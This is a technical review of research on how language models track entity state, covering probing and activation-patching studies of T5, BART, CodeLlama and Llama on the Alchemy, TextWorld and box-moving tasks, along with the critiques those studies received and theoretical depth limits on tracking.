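Li, Nye and Andreas changed the localizer to find out where the information was. In Alchemy, they trained a separate probe for each token of a beaker's opening description, and for the matching tokens in the descriptions of its neighbours. Probes on the colour word did best. Probes on tokens from another beaker's description did hardly better than always predicting the most frequent final state, which scores 32.4%. They compare these tests to control tasks, because a probe that could learn beaker states without the right vectors should have done well on the wrong ones too. In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was therefore at the words for that beaker.

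The result for TextWorld is much less clear. Li, Nye and Andreas paired each entity at random with another from the same text and read its state from the other's mentions. For example, the probe might have to tell from the words "old key" whether the chest was open. On the texts where this was possible, T5's accuracy on single entities fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%, and BART's from 91.3% to 88.9%. They conclude that an entity's state is roughly localized to its own mentions, to a degree that depends on the model and the data. For TextWorld, that conclusion seems stronger than these small drops support. Perhaps T5 spreads information about every object over the whole text, or perhaps many of the answers are so predictable that the choice of vectors hardly matters.

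They also compared the first and last mentions of an entity in TextWorld. For T5, probing the last mention recovered the correct state for 97.6% of single entities and 58.6% of whole states, compared with 95.9% and 51.5% for the first mention. The last mention alone did slightly better than the average over all mentions, which suggests that averaging in earlier mentions diluted the information. Even the first mention does well because the encoder has no causal mask, so tokens there can attend to later text.

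A probe could read a relation between two entities, such as whether the key is in the chest, from the mentions of either entity alone. For T5, a probe that used one entity recovered all the relations in 55.5% of texts, compared with 54.4% when it averaged the vectors of both. For BART, the probe did better with both entities, at 49.6% compared with 41.4%.

### Swapping one beaker's vectors

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li, Nye and Andreas also changed the encodings and observed what the decoder wrote next. They generated Alchemy texts from templates, such as two texts with the same opening description, one ending by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description in the first encoding with those from the second, creating a mixed encoding that no real text had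 produced. If the decoder gets a beaker's contents from the vectors at that beaker's description, it should now behave as though both beakers were empty and avoid any instruction to pour, drain or mix either one.

With the mixed encoding, 75.4% of T5's instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, up from 20.4% and 16.1%. The swap was not fully effective, since BART's instructions were consistent with the second beaker being empty in 64.8% of cases after the swap, but in 87.7% when the text said that beaker had been drained. Still, the vectors at a beaker's opening description affect what the decoder writes, and they contain information from a later sentence.

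### Valid instructions and trivial cases

The first contrary result came from the model's predictions. In *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, Toshniwal (2022) trained BART to predict the next Alchemy instruction, as Li, Nye and Andreas had done. He then constructed 100 cases in which he knew exactly which instructions were possible. For instance, it is impossible to pour from an empty beaker. He ranked possible and impossible instructions by the probability BART assigned them, and the top-ranked instruction was possible in 48 of the 100 cases. Choosing at random gives 45.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.65, so BART did no better than chance.

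Toshniwal also trained BART to write out the true state of the beakers as well as the next instruction. Two versions of this training raised the number of possible first choices to 70 and 74. When tested on the state directly, the version that did better at that task got 92.2% of beakers and 57.8% of whole states right. So a model of BART's size can learn to track the beakers and to use what it has tracked. Toshniwal concludes that ordinary training on the instructions had not taught the model the state or, more cautiously, had not taught it to use the state when predicting the next instruction.

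This is compatible with the swapping experiment, even though the vectors plainly influenced the next instruction there, because that experiment required less of BART. The model only had to avoid beakers that a single sentence had drained, while Toshniwal's cases required an instruction that was possible given everything that had happened so far.

Kim and Schuster found a likely reason a year later, when they re-examined the probe's results on Alchemy. In 62.7% of the cases where the probe had to predict a beaker's contents, the beaker was still in its initial state. In another 24.9%, it had held liquid and was now empty, so a word like "drain" could be enough to predict the answer. The probe was correct on 86.8% of these trivial cases, which together make up 87.6% of the data. In the other 12.4%, the beaker had new contents that depended on both its earlier contents and the instructions,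 and the probe was correct only 3.1% of the time.

The error analysis in the original study, by Li, Nye and Andreas, supports this. The BART probe was wrong about 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. Two thirds of the changed beakers had ended up empty. If the probe was right about almost none of the remaining third, it must have been right about roughly four in five of the emptied ones to reach 55% overall on changed beakers. Every wrong answer was either the beaker's initial contents (36.8%) or "empty" (63.2%). The probe seems to have distinguished little more than whether a beaker was unchanged or empty.

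Even detecting that a beaker is now empty requires some binding. The opening description of the fourth beaker gives its colour and amount, so the vectors at those words could reveal that the beaker is now empty only if the encoder had connected a later instruction with that beaker. But the probe results don't show that the encoder combined the earlier contents with one or more changes to work out the new contents.

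Kim and Schuster leave open whether the 3.1% reflects a lack of tracking or a problem with the task, since Alchemy also requires arithmetic and some knowledge of how colours mix. An answer of three units of brown counts as a complete failure when the correct answer is four, and Toshniwal counts 210 possible states for each beaker.

Kim and Schuster also object that some TextWorld propositions have the same answer in every game, such as whether the chest of drawers is in the bedroom, and that many others nearly always do. Giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading the text, is right 88.5% of the time. That makes T5's 96.9% less impressive, although it still removes almost three quarters of the baseline's errors. Kim and Schuster do not split the TextWorld results into changed and unchanged states, so their objection is less damaging there than in Alchemy. However,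 reading a state from the wrong entity's mentions had only a small effect, which suggests that many of the answers were predictable.

The other objection concerns the swapping experiment, where the transplanted vectors always came from a beaker that had just been drained completely. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" affected the vectors, but not that they contained the beaker's state in general. To test for that, Kim and Schuster suggest repeating the experiment with operations that do not reveal the final state. The model may have compared amounts, since each sentence includes one and "drain 2" empties a beaker only if it held two units. But the experiment included no partly drained beakers, so it cannot establish whether the model did this.

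Both sides accept the figures but disagree about how to interpret them. Li gave Kim and Schuster the original model outputs, and the 2021 study had already reported both the 62.7% baseline and the higher error rate on changed beakers. The 2021 study addressed the charge that the probe merely exploits wording by noting that a rule that assumes nothing has changed does much worse than the probe, especially on whole states. This answers the charge that the probe only copies the opening description, but not the one about emptied beakers. In 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron sided with the critics and attributed most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases.

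### Why the results do not carry over to decoder-only models

In Alchemy, the probe did best at the colour word in a beaker's opening description, which comes before all the instructions. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask stops a token from attending to later text, so a probe at that word could hardly beat a baseline that assumes nothing has changed, even if the model tracked the beakers well at other positions.

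Reading from the last mention instead solves this only if the text describing each change names the entity it affects. In an example from Li, Nye and Andreas, a chest contains only a key, and the player picks up the key. The chest is now empty, but the sentence does not mention it. T5 can still revise its vector at "chest", but a GPT or Llama model cannot. Any record in those models that the chest is empty has to be at a later word, such as "key". The box task avoids this problem because the description of each standard operation names every box that changes.

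The two tasks also differ in when the queried entity is chosen. T5's encoder processes the whole text before the probe selects a beaker, and nothing in the text indicates which beaker that will be. In the box task, the text names the queried box just before the final token, so good accuracy on that box at the final token may come from computation the model did only after the query. Such computation can't explain T5's accuracy on single beakers.

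The models also differ in size and training. T5 in these experiments had 220 million parameters and additional training on the kind of text the researchers then probed. CodeLlama, in Tang and colleagues' main experiments, has 13 billion parameters and received no additional training on the boxes. The only left-to-right model in this early work is Gupta and Durrett's GPT, and their attempt to read an ingredient's state from an encoding made without the ingredient's name did worse than a simple rule. In a decoder-only model, a probe for the current state of every box has to read from positions late enough to reflect all the operations, and the final token is the simplest choice.

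## Does the last token hold every box's contents or only those of the box asked about?

In their ICML 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues chose the final token for their central experiment. When the model reaches that token, the last "the", it has processed the opening description, up to twelve operations and the question, so the vector there is a natural place to look for a complete record of the boxes.

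### Two hypotheses about one vector

Under a global hypothesis, the model condenses the contents of all seven boxes into the vector at "the". In the running example, the vector would encode that the clock is in Box 2 and the television in Box 3, even though the question is about Box 1. Under a local hypothesis, the vector encodes only the contents of Box 1.

The local probes should succeed under either hypothesis, because the answer depends on the contents of Box 1. Only the global probes can distinguish the hypotheses, since they should succeed if the global hypothesis is true and fail if the local one is. Support for the local hypothesis therefore has to come from a negative result, the failure of 100 linear classifiers to find global state.

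We might expect the local hypothesis to be true because only one box matters for predicting the next word. Tang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models mostly compute what the current goal requires, and that ordinary training does little to make them learn anything else.

### The results

The first model was CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code. Its global probes were less than 30% accurate, though still better than the roughly 12% expected from uniform guessing. The local probes reached 89%, and the mention probes also scored high. The vector seems to contain the names of the objects in the story and to single out the ones in the queried box, but not to encode where the others are, at least not in a form that a linear probe can recover.

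Llama-3.1-70B, which is five times as large, produced the same pattern, so the result is not specific to one mid-sized model trained on code. Tang and colleagues also looked for the global state at other positions, including the full stop before the question, and did not find it there either.

They conclude that these models gather the relevant information about one box at the last token, once the question has identified the box, rather than keeping a consistent record of the whole world in a fixed-length vector.

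### How good are the local probes?

The gap between 89% and 30% exaggerates the contrast, because the two numbers have different baselines. Tang and colleagues also report 63% recall and 57% precision for the local probes, which means that for every 100 objects in the queried box, the probes find 63 and wrongly add about 48 others.

Together, the three figures show that an accuracy of 89% means little here. Nearly all the wrongly added objects are probably ones that the text has named, since the vector separates those from the rest. If so, and if a share s of the named objects is in the queried box, the probes make 0.37s errors by missing objects and 0.48s by adding them. These must add up to the 11% of named objects that the probes get wrong, so s is about 13%. A probe that called every object absent would then have a non-trivial accuracy of about 87%, only two points below the trained probes.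 Recall and precision are fairer measures because they give no credit for correctly calling an object absent.

By these measures the local probes are useful but far from perfect. They do much better than local probes at the box number two tokens earlier, the "1" in "Box 1 contains the", where non-trivial accuracy was 77%, recall 36% and precision 9%. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model assembles the contents of the queried box only after the query phrase. However, they also describe probes at earlier box numbers, which received only the last layer. If the probes at "1" did too, the comparison is weaker evidence, because the last-layer vector at "1" serves mainly to predict the word "contains". The contents of Box 1 might be easier to read from a middle layer at that token.

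The global score also needs a better baseline than 12%. A third of the operations are removals, so a text with twelve operations removes about four objects. Under the text generator's settings, the opening description names about nine objects on average, and the put operations add about four more. A probe that always predicted "not present" would be right for roughly four of the thirteen named objects, or 30%. Averaged over texts of all lengths, it would score nearer 20%. The class weights discourage the probes from always making this prediction, but a score somewhat above 12% is still no evidence that they can identify any object's location.

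### Could the models do the task?

Tang and colleagues ran the probes on plain texts, without instructions or worked examples, and both models usually fail the task in this format. A model that cannot correctly list one box's contents is unlikely to have an accurate record of all seven boxes. The table gives the percentage of answers that listed exactly the right objects, by the number of operations that had affected the queried box.

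| Model and prompt | 1 operation | 2 operations | 3 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, plain text (used for the probes) | 5.1 | 23.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| The same, leaving out empty boxes | 12.6 | 28.5 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B, two worked examples | 16.1 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain text (used for the probes) | 28.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
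| Llama-3.1-70B, two examples that list every box | 91.5 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 55.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B can track boxes, but the replication tested it in the format where it is least accurate. After one relevant operation, its accuracy in that format is 28.8%, compared with 75.2% when the prompt includes an instruction without examples and 91.3% when it includes two examples.

These scores understate the models' ability at the final "the", because without examples there is little indication that the list should be complete. On separate texts with a single put operation, CodeLlama-13B gave the full contents in 19% of cases, but the first object it named was correct in 91%. It often listed either the objects from the opening description or the newly added ones, but rarely both. With a single remove operation, the first object was correct in about 84% of cases and the full list in 32%. Tang and colleagues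 cite these abilities and the success of the local probes as reasons for studying the model in this format. The plain format also has the fewest tokens, which kept the computation manageable.

That seems a reasonable defence of the finding about the queried box. It is less convincing for the global hypothesis, because naming one correct object first doesn't require the model to combine several operations. The box may still contain an object from the opening description, and naming any such object counts as correct.

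Tang and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt may also change how a model does the task. In CodeLlama-13B, they found that the effect of removing an object from a box spread to neighbouring boxes in plain texts, but much less when the prompt included two examples. If so, the information that the probes missed in plain texts might be present when the prompt includes examples. One could check this by repeating the global probes with the two-example prompt and scoring them separately on the texts that the model answers correctly.

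### A test on models that succeed

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies models that mostly solve their task, although the task is much easier. Each text describes three boxes with one object in each, then a swap of two boxes' contents, followed by a question about one box. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After R and S swap contents, the question is what Box R contains. Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B gave the right object the highest score of the three in 99 to 100% of cases, and Llama3.2-3B did so in 71%.

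Oh and Demberg compared two hypotheses much like those of Tang and colleagues. A model could update its record of every box at the swap, or keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it retrieves an answer. They replaced the model's activations at one position with those from a different text and observed how the scores of the possible answers changed, rather than training probes.

The full stop after the swap sentence is a good place for this test because the question has not yet appeared. If the vector there contained the complete new state, replacing it should change the model's answers about all three boxes. Oh and Demberg found that replacing it affected only answers about the box in the original question. Replacing the vector at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box they asked about. They conclude that some information about the swap is present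 before the question, but that the model works out the answer mainly during retrieval. They got consistent results with more boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap, and they say their finding agrees with that of Tang and colleagues.

The agreement makes it less likely that the global probes failed merely because the models were weak. But a replacement at the full stop leaves the vectors at the other words of the swap sentence unchanged, so a record stored at "R" and "S" could survive it. The method also detects only information that affects the answer. A vector could contain the toy's location without the model ever using it, and a probe would be the right way to test for this. Oh and Demberg say future work should test several swaps, larger sets of objects, and put and remove operations.

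Other later work on entity tracking does not settle the question. Drożdż and Heilbron, for example, cite the probe study but test only the models' answers. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication of the local and global probes.

### After the question, only one box matters

Probing the final "the" is a good way to find out what the model uses to answer, but it reveals little about whether the model ever had a global record, because by then the question has made six of the seven boxes irrelevant. The model could have kept a full record at an earlier token and copied only Box 1's contents to the end.

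Testing the full stop before the question partly addresses this worry, because the model cannot yet have discarded the other six boxes there. But in a plain text without examples, nothing before the full stop indicates that a question will follow rather than another operation. Two examples in the prompt would show that a statement about some box comes next, giving the model more reason to prepare for it.

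A single-position probe also cannot rule out that the model stores the boxes' contents across the latest mentions of the boxes. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that state need not be a single representation. A model following two moving entities can update the location of each independently. Tang and colleagues draw a conclusion from these probes about a single fixed-length vector, and the experiment cannot support a broader one.

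### How many stories did each class have?

The amount of training data seems to me the most serious remaining doubt about the probes.

Tang and colleagues give the size of each subset as around 700, or about 5,000 sentences. They probably mean that a subset contains about 700 stories, with a question about each of the seven boxes, since 700 × 7 = 4,900.

The seven texts from one story have the same global labels, so they provide only one independent example of each object's location. The generator's settings put about nine of the 100 objects in boxes at any time. This gives the following rough counts for a single object such as the watch:

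| Probe | What it must learn to recognise | Stories that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | the text has named the watch | about 80 |
| Local | the watch is in the queried box | about 65 |
| Global | the watch is in Box 1 (and likewise for each other box) | about 9 per box |

A global probe on CodeLlama-13B, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, had to learn 5,120 weights for "Box 1" from about nine stories. The local probes have as many weights per answer, but about seven times as many independent examples of the relevant case. At the full stop, the seven texts from one story have the same vector as well as the same labels, so they amount to a single example.

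If Tang and colleagues instead drew the 5,000 texts one by one from the whole training split, most would come from different stories, and each box would have about 60 texts, some of them earlier and later stages of the same story. That would still be few, but much less worrying.

If the model marked "watch in Box 1" with a large, consistent direction in the vector, nine stories might well be enough to reveal it. The failure of the global probes is therefore better evidence against a strong signal of this kind than against a faint one. The mention probes do not settle whether a faint signal exists, because they show only that the training procedure works with about 80 positive stories. The replication on Llama-3.1-70B does not settle it either, because that model's vectors are even longer, with 8,192 entries, and Tang and colleagues describe the same data for both models.

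Training the global probes on the full training split would ease the shortage. The split contains 2,250 sequences of twelve operations, or 27,000 stories if each stage counts separately, which would provide about 360 stories for each object and box. Tang and colleagues used the full split for another set of probes in the same study to get more examples of the rare classes.

### Codes that separate probes could miss

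Each global probe learns about one object separately, so the thousands of examples that show where other objects are don't help train the probe for the watch. Separate training works if the model has a separate direction for each pair of object and box, but a model could represent locations differently.

It could, for example, identify things by the order in which the text mentions them. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how models represent the queried fact in texts that state four facts about different people. On sets of words that the researchers had not used to fit the pattern, the fact's place in the order explained 66% of the relevant variation in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. The identity of the queried person explained none. To separate the order of facts from the order of names, the study also used sentences with two subjects. After "Alice and Bob eat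 the apple", for instance, Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. The models' vectors matched the order of facts in 96 to 99% of such cases.

Suppose a model recorded in the same way that the fifth object is in the fourth box. The watch might be the fifth object in one story and the ninth in another, so there would be no fixed direction for "watch in Box 1", and a linear probe for the watch would find little. A probe that predicts the location of the fifth object, rather than of the watch, could still find the information in the vector. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* covers only the fact being asked about, so it gives no reason to think that models store the other locations at the last token, but it does show that an entity's name can be the wrong basis for a probe.

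This problem affects the global probes more than the local ones. The local probes did best around the final layers, where the model is about to produce a word and must convert whatever code it uses into scores for particular words. It does this with a nearly linear formula, so a local probe near the output can rely on something close to the model's own scores for "peach" or "watch". The model doesn't need to convert the television's location into a similar form, because "television" is not part of the answer.

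A different probe design has found information about several entities at one position. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in turn, using four sentences per character to imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B at the full stop of every sentence, in layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

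The probe has four linear classifiers shared by all characters. Separate weights for each character set how much each classifier contributes at a given position. This lets the probe learn that the model may represent a trait one way while the text describes the character and another way afterwards. The probe was almost always right about the current character and did well on the previous one. It did worse on earlier characters, except the first, whose trait it could still read far into the text. The classifiers for the current and previous characters used almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights.

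The box task is harder, because objects move and a box can hold up to three of them. Still, Bogdan and Lindsey show that a single vector can contain facts about several entities, in codes that depend on each entity's place in the text. Separate probes for each position and character gave similar results, so the shared classifiers were not essential. Those probes also had far more training data, with 8,000 prompts and only 15 traits. For the boxes, a comparable probe would share its weights across objects, so that every object in every story would help it learn to recognize "in Box 1".

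### Scoring both sets of probes on one scale

A researcher can compare the local and global probes fairly without training new ones. For a text about Box 1, the objects that the global probes place in Box 1 are a prediction of the queried box's contents, and the researcher can compute its recall and precision exactly as for the local probes.

Ranking the objects by the probability that each set of probes assigns them would be better still, because the class weights may make one set more likely to predict that an object is present. In the running example, the researcher would take the three highest-ranked objects from each set and count how many are really in Box 1.

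This comparison would also test the global probes, because a linear probe can locate the objects in the queried box with no information about any other box. The local probes have shown that the vector contains information about the queried box, and a global probe can use it if the vector also encodes that box's number. Suppose the query is about Box 1. The encoded number adds 2 to the score of Box 1, a signal that the watch is in the queried box adds 4 to the score of every box, and "not present" always scores 3. When the watch is in Box 1, that box scores 6, the other boxes 4 and "not present" 3, so the probe correctly answers "Box 1". When the watch is elsewhere, Box 1 scores 2, the other boxes 0 and "not present" 3, so the probe answers "not present".

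If the global probes match the local ones on the queried box but fail on the other six, the case for the local hypothesis becomes much stronger, because their success on the queried box shows that they can find a location when one is available. If they fail even on the queried box, the problem is in the probes or their training, and their failure on the other boxes is weak evidence about the model.

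The published score does not distinguish these outcomes. By the estimate above, about 13% of the named objects are in the queried box. A probe that placed all of these correctly and guessed among the eight answers for the rest would have a non-trivial accuracy of 0.13 + 0.87/8, or about 24%. That is within the reported range, but a poorly trained probe with a slight preference for "not present" would also score in that range.

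## Does the model update the state step by step?

If the final token has no record of the boxes, the model could still keep one elsewhere. In the running example, it could update across tokens, revising its record of Box 1 at the put sentence and again at the move sentence, and storing each result at the "1" that ends the sentence. Or it could update across layers, all at the final "the", starting with the peach in the lower layers, then adding the watch and, in higher layers, the apple. Tang and colleagues tested for both and concluded that the models do neither.

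### Updating across tokens

The first test uses 100 binary probes, trained at the box numbers in the operation sentences. The label is whether an object is in that box at that point in the story. In the labels for the put sentence, box 1 contains the peach and the watch. For the remove sentence, box 2 contains only the clock. For the move sentence, box 0 is empty and box 1 contains the peach, the watch and the apple.

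| Model | Non-trivial accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% |

For every 100 objects actually in these boxes, the CodeLlama probes detect 29 and give about 194 false positives, while the Llama probes detect 51 and give about 289. Accuracy is no more informative here than at the final token. Under the text generator's settings, a box that an operation has just changed holds roughly 12% of the objects named so far, so always answering "absent" would score about 88%.

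If 12% of the named objects are present and CodeLlama's probes miss 71% of those, the misses account for 8.5 of the 12 points of error on named objects. The remaining 3.5 points can include only about 29 of the 194 wrong additions, so the rest must be objects that the story has not named. A vector that represented the story's objects but not their boxes should produce errors mainly among the named objects, so these probes seem to have found little information about objects of any kind.

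The reason may be that Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer here, where the vector mainly serves to predict the next token, usually a full stop after these box numbers. Later tokens cannot access the last layer's output at earlier positions, because attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below. A record kept for later use would therefore have to be in a lower layer, and it need not persist to the last one.

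Another experiment in the same study probed lower layers, with three possible answers for each pair of object and box: the object is there, has been removed, or was never there. In CodeLlama, probes at around layers 5 to 10 were accurate about the object and box in the current sentence, but information about removals did not accumulate from one sentence to the next. For removals, at least, this is better evidence against a running record than the last-layer result.

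### Updating across layers

The second test used the final "the". In the running example, Box 1 contains the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. Tang and colleagues trained a separate set of 100 binary probes for each of these three states at every layer. If the model applies the operations one after another, layer by layer, the probes for older states should be most accurate at lower layers than the probes for the final state.

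If the model combines the operations in parallel, the probes for older states should peak around the same layers as the others, but with lower scores. Those scores can still be fairly high, because successive states share most of their labels. In the running example, a probe for the original contents of Box 1 that output the final contents instead would be right about seven of the nine named objects, all except the watch and the apple.

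The results for CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B followed the parallel pattern. Probes for older states had no consistent advantage in lower layers, regardless of how many operations had affected the queried box. Tang and colleagues included only texts for which the model answered correctly. CodeLlama-13B rarely answers correctly after many operations, so the Llama-3.1-70B results are more informative for long histories.

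This test is more convincing than the one at the box numbers because it depends on where the accuracy peaks rather than on how high it is. But it rules out only one alternative to parallel processing. A model could also combine neighbouring operations into groups and then combine the groups, and the older states would then never appear in order at the final token.

### What transformers learn when trained to track

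Small transformers do learn to group operations in this way when they are trained on permutations, or rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the current arrangement after every permutation in a sequence. Here is a short example with three boxes and four swaps:

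| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | apple | book | clock |
| swapping Boxes 1 and 2 | book | apple | clock |
| swapping Boxes 2 and 3 | book | clock | apple |
| swapping Boxes 1 and 2 | clock | book | apple |
| swapping Boxes 2 and 3 | clock | apple | book |

Li, Guo and Andreas considered four algorithms. The sequential algorithm works out the rows in order and needs about one layer per swap. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters has only 12 layers, so it could not handle 100 permutations this way.

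The associative algorithm first works out the combined effect of neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps send the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, of Box 2 to Box 1 and of Box 3 to Box 2. The last two swaps have the same combined effect. Applying this effect twice takes the apple from Box 1 to Box 3 and then to Box 2, the correct box. The algorithm needs two rounds rather than four. Each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 swaps.

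A parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers regardless of the sequence's length. Such an algorithm exists for three objects because two running counts, one modulo 2 and the other modulo 3, determine the arrangement. The fourth algorithm, parity-associative, first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even. After four swaps, for example, the number is even, so only three of the six arrangements are possible. A version of the associative algorithm then determines which of the three is correct.

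To tell these apart, Li, Guo and Andreas used linear probes and an intervention called prefix patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first permutation and ran the model on the second. In one layer, they replaced the vectors up to some position with those from the first sequence, then checked whether the model gave the first sequence's answer. As information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence, the replacement has to cover more positions to change the model's answer.

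| Algorithm | Expected probe result | Positions to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more state readable with each layer | one more with each layer |
| Parallel | all states readable after a fixed number of layers | only the first, until a fixed layer; then the whole sequence |
| Associative | states readable after 2, 4, 8 and more permutations | twice as many with each layer |
| Parity-associative | the same for full states, but odd or even readable early for all of them | twice as many with each layer for a partial effect; soon the whole sequence for the full effect |

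Every model that Li, Guo and Andreas examined in this way matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and the two methods always agreed on which. None matched the sequential or parallel pattern, even for three objects. In parity-associative models trained on three objects, the probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third from around the second layer, as expected if only whether the arrangement is odd or even is known. Changing the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a model learned. The associative models generally performed better on long sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses an algorithm, and that their results may not extend to situations described in ordinary language.

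These findings also affect how to interpret the test at the final "the". In an associative model, the last position first holds the joint effect of the last two swaps, then of the last four. It does not pass through the older states in order, so probes for those states would not show the sequential pattern there either. The two studies differ most clearly at the earlier positions. A model trained on permutations has the current state in its last layer after every permutation because it has to output that state there, whereas a language model reading about boxes only has to output punctuation at the corresponding place.

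This difference in training probably explains part of the contrast. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tracking into ordinary next-token prediction. The training texts were records of code in which variables change and a print statement occasionally reveals the state. Some linear recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from token to token, learned the task well, but transformers failed.

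### Why named objects make lookup sufficient

Tang and colleagues suspect a different cause. The box task names every object that moves, so as long as each object is unique and every operation is valid, a model can look up the last sentence about each object, for all objects at once, without working out any intermediate state.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, give an example that makes the difference clear. The right-hand column is theirs, lightly shortened, and the left-hand column tells the same story with names:

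| Step | Objects named | Objects not named |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The apple is in Box A and Box B is empty. | The apple is in Box A and Box B is empty. |
| 1 | Move the apple from Box A to Box B. | Move the contents of Box A to Box B. |
| 2 | Put the book into Box A. | Put the book into Box A. |
| 3 | Move the apple from Box B to Box A. | Move the contents of Box B to Box A. |

In both versions, Box A ends up with the apple and the book. In the version with names, the last sentence about the apple is step 3 and the last about the book is step 2. Both give Box A as the destination, so a lookup can ignore step 1. Without names, no sentence after the opening mentions the apple. Step 3 moves whatever is in Box B to Box A, and the contents of Box B depend on step 1, which depends on the opening. If step 1 had moved the contents of Box A to a third box, step 3 would move nothing, and Box A would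 contain only the book.

Language models appear to use lookup when names are available. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in GPT-2 XL that attend from the final token to the destination box in the last relevant move sentence.

### How much depth does tracking need?

Without names, the model has to follow a chain. Fagnou and colleagues prove that a chain of n dependent updates requires at least log₂(n + 1) attention layers, rounded up. The proof assumes that one layer can connect a state only to the states it directly depends on. Each state is then linked to what lies two steps back after one layer and four steps back after two, and the distance keeps doubling with each layer, as in the associative algorithm. The example above has a chain of two updates and needs two layers. Fagnou and colleagues also trained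 small transformers on an artificial task with chains of up to 15 references, where the bound is four layers. The transformers reached 49.9% accuracy with one layer, 98.5% with four and 100% with five.

They also built a harder version of the box data. No move sentence in it names an object, and only half the boxes contain anything, so each object moves more often. They compared ordinary attention with a modified layer that can follow a whole chain at once. If A is the matrix of attention weights between positions, A² gives the two-step connections and A³ the three-step ones. The modified layer replaces A with a rescaled version of A + γA² + γ²A³ + …, where γ = 0.9. The table shows how often models trained on each dataset correctly gave the full contents of every box.

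| Model | Moves mostly with names | Moves without names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 45.1% | 58.8% |
| 3 layers | 65.3% | 84.8% |
| 4 layers | 83.7% | 94.3% |
| 5 layers | 84.6% | 97.0% |
| 2 layers, the second modified | 70.6% | 99.1% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the dataset without names includes many short stories and the other uses longer ones. Adding ordinary layers helps about equally in both, which gives no evidence that depth matters more without names. However, with the modified layer, two layers outperform five ordinary ones when the objects have no names, but do worse than four ordinary ones when most objects have names. This fits the idea that following chains is the main difficulty only in the dataset without names.

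Doubling still requires more layers for longer chains, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises the circuit-complexity result that fixed-depth transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates that compare a count of their inputs with a threshold. Tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, as theorists generally conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many permutations in one pass.

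The box world has this problem when moves don't name the objects. Suppose Boxes 1 to 5 hold one object each and Box 6 is empty. Moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 6, then of Box 2 to Box 1, then of Box 6 to Box 2 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, and a series of such swaps can produce any permutation. When moves name the objects, the last-mention rule needs no additional depth for longer stories, so the theoretical limit applies only to the wording without names. Because the limit concerns stories of unlimited length, it cannot explain failures on a dozen operations in a model with dozens of layers.

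### When lookup is not available

Language models can fail to track state internally even when the operations don't name the entities, so names are not the only obstacle. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters on a task where four letters start in four boxes and each operation names only the two positions to swap. When the models had to answer immediately, even the largest did no better than chance after four or more swaps. The 12 models that could track the letters reasonably well in writing averaged 4.1% without written steps, compared with 4.2% for guessing among the 24 arrangements. With two swaps, accuracy in the post-trained Qwen3 models increased with size, from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest.

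Four swaps take only two rounds of the associative algorithm, so lack of depth can't explain why the pretrained models fail. The small models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained could follow far longer sequences. The pretrained models seem either never to have learned a suitable procedure or not to apply it to this text. If naming objects discourages tracking, it probably does so during training, when models can continue most texts without tracking anything.

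The result is very different when the model writes out the steps. The largest post-trained Qwen3 model wrote the full arrangement after each swap and got 99.7% of the 24-swap problems right. Xin then replaced one arrangement in a partly written solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. In 99.6% of cases, its later steps and answer followed from the wrong arrangement. The model was updating the state step by step, but it stored the state in the text, where the next step could use it.

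Tracking state in written reasoning also has limits. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, but five models solved at most one.

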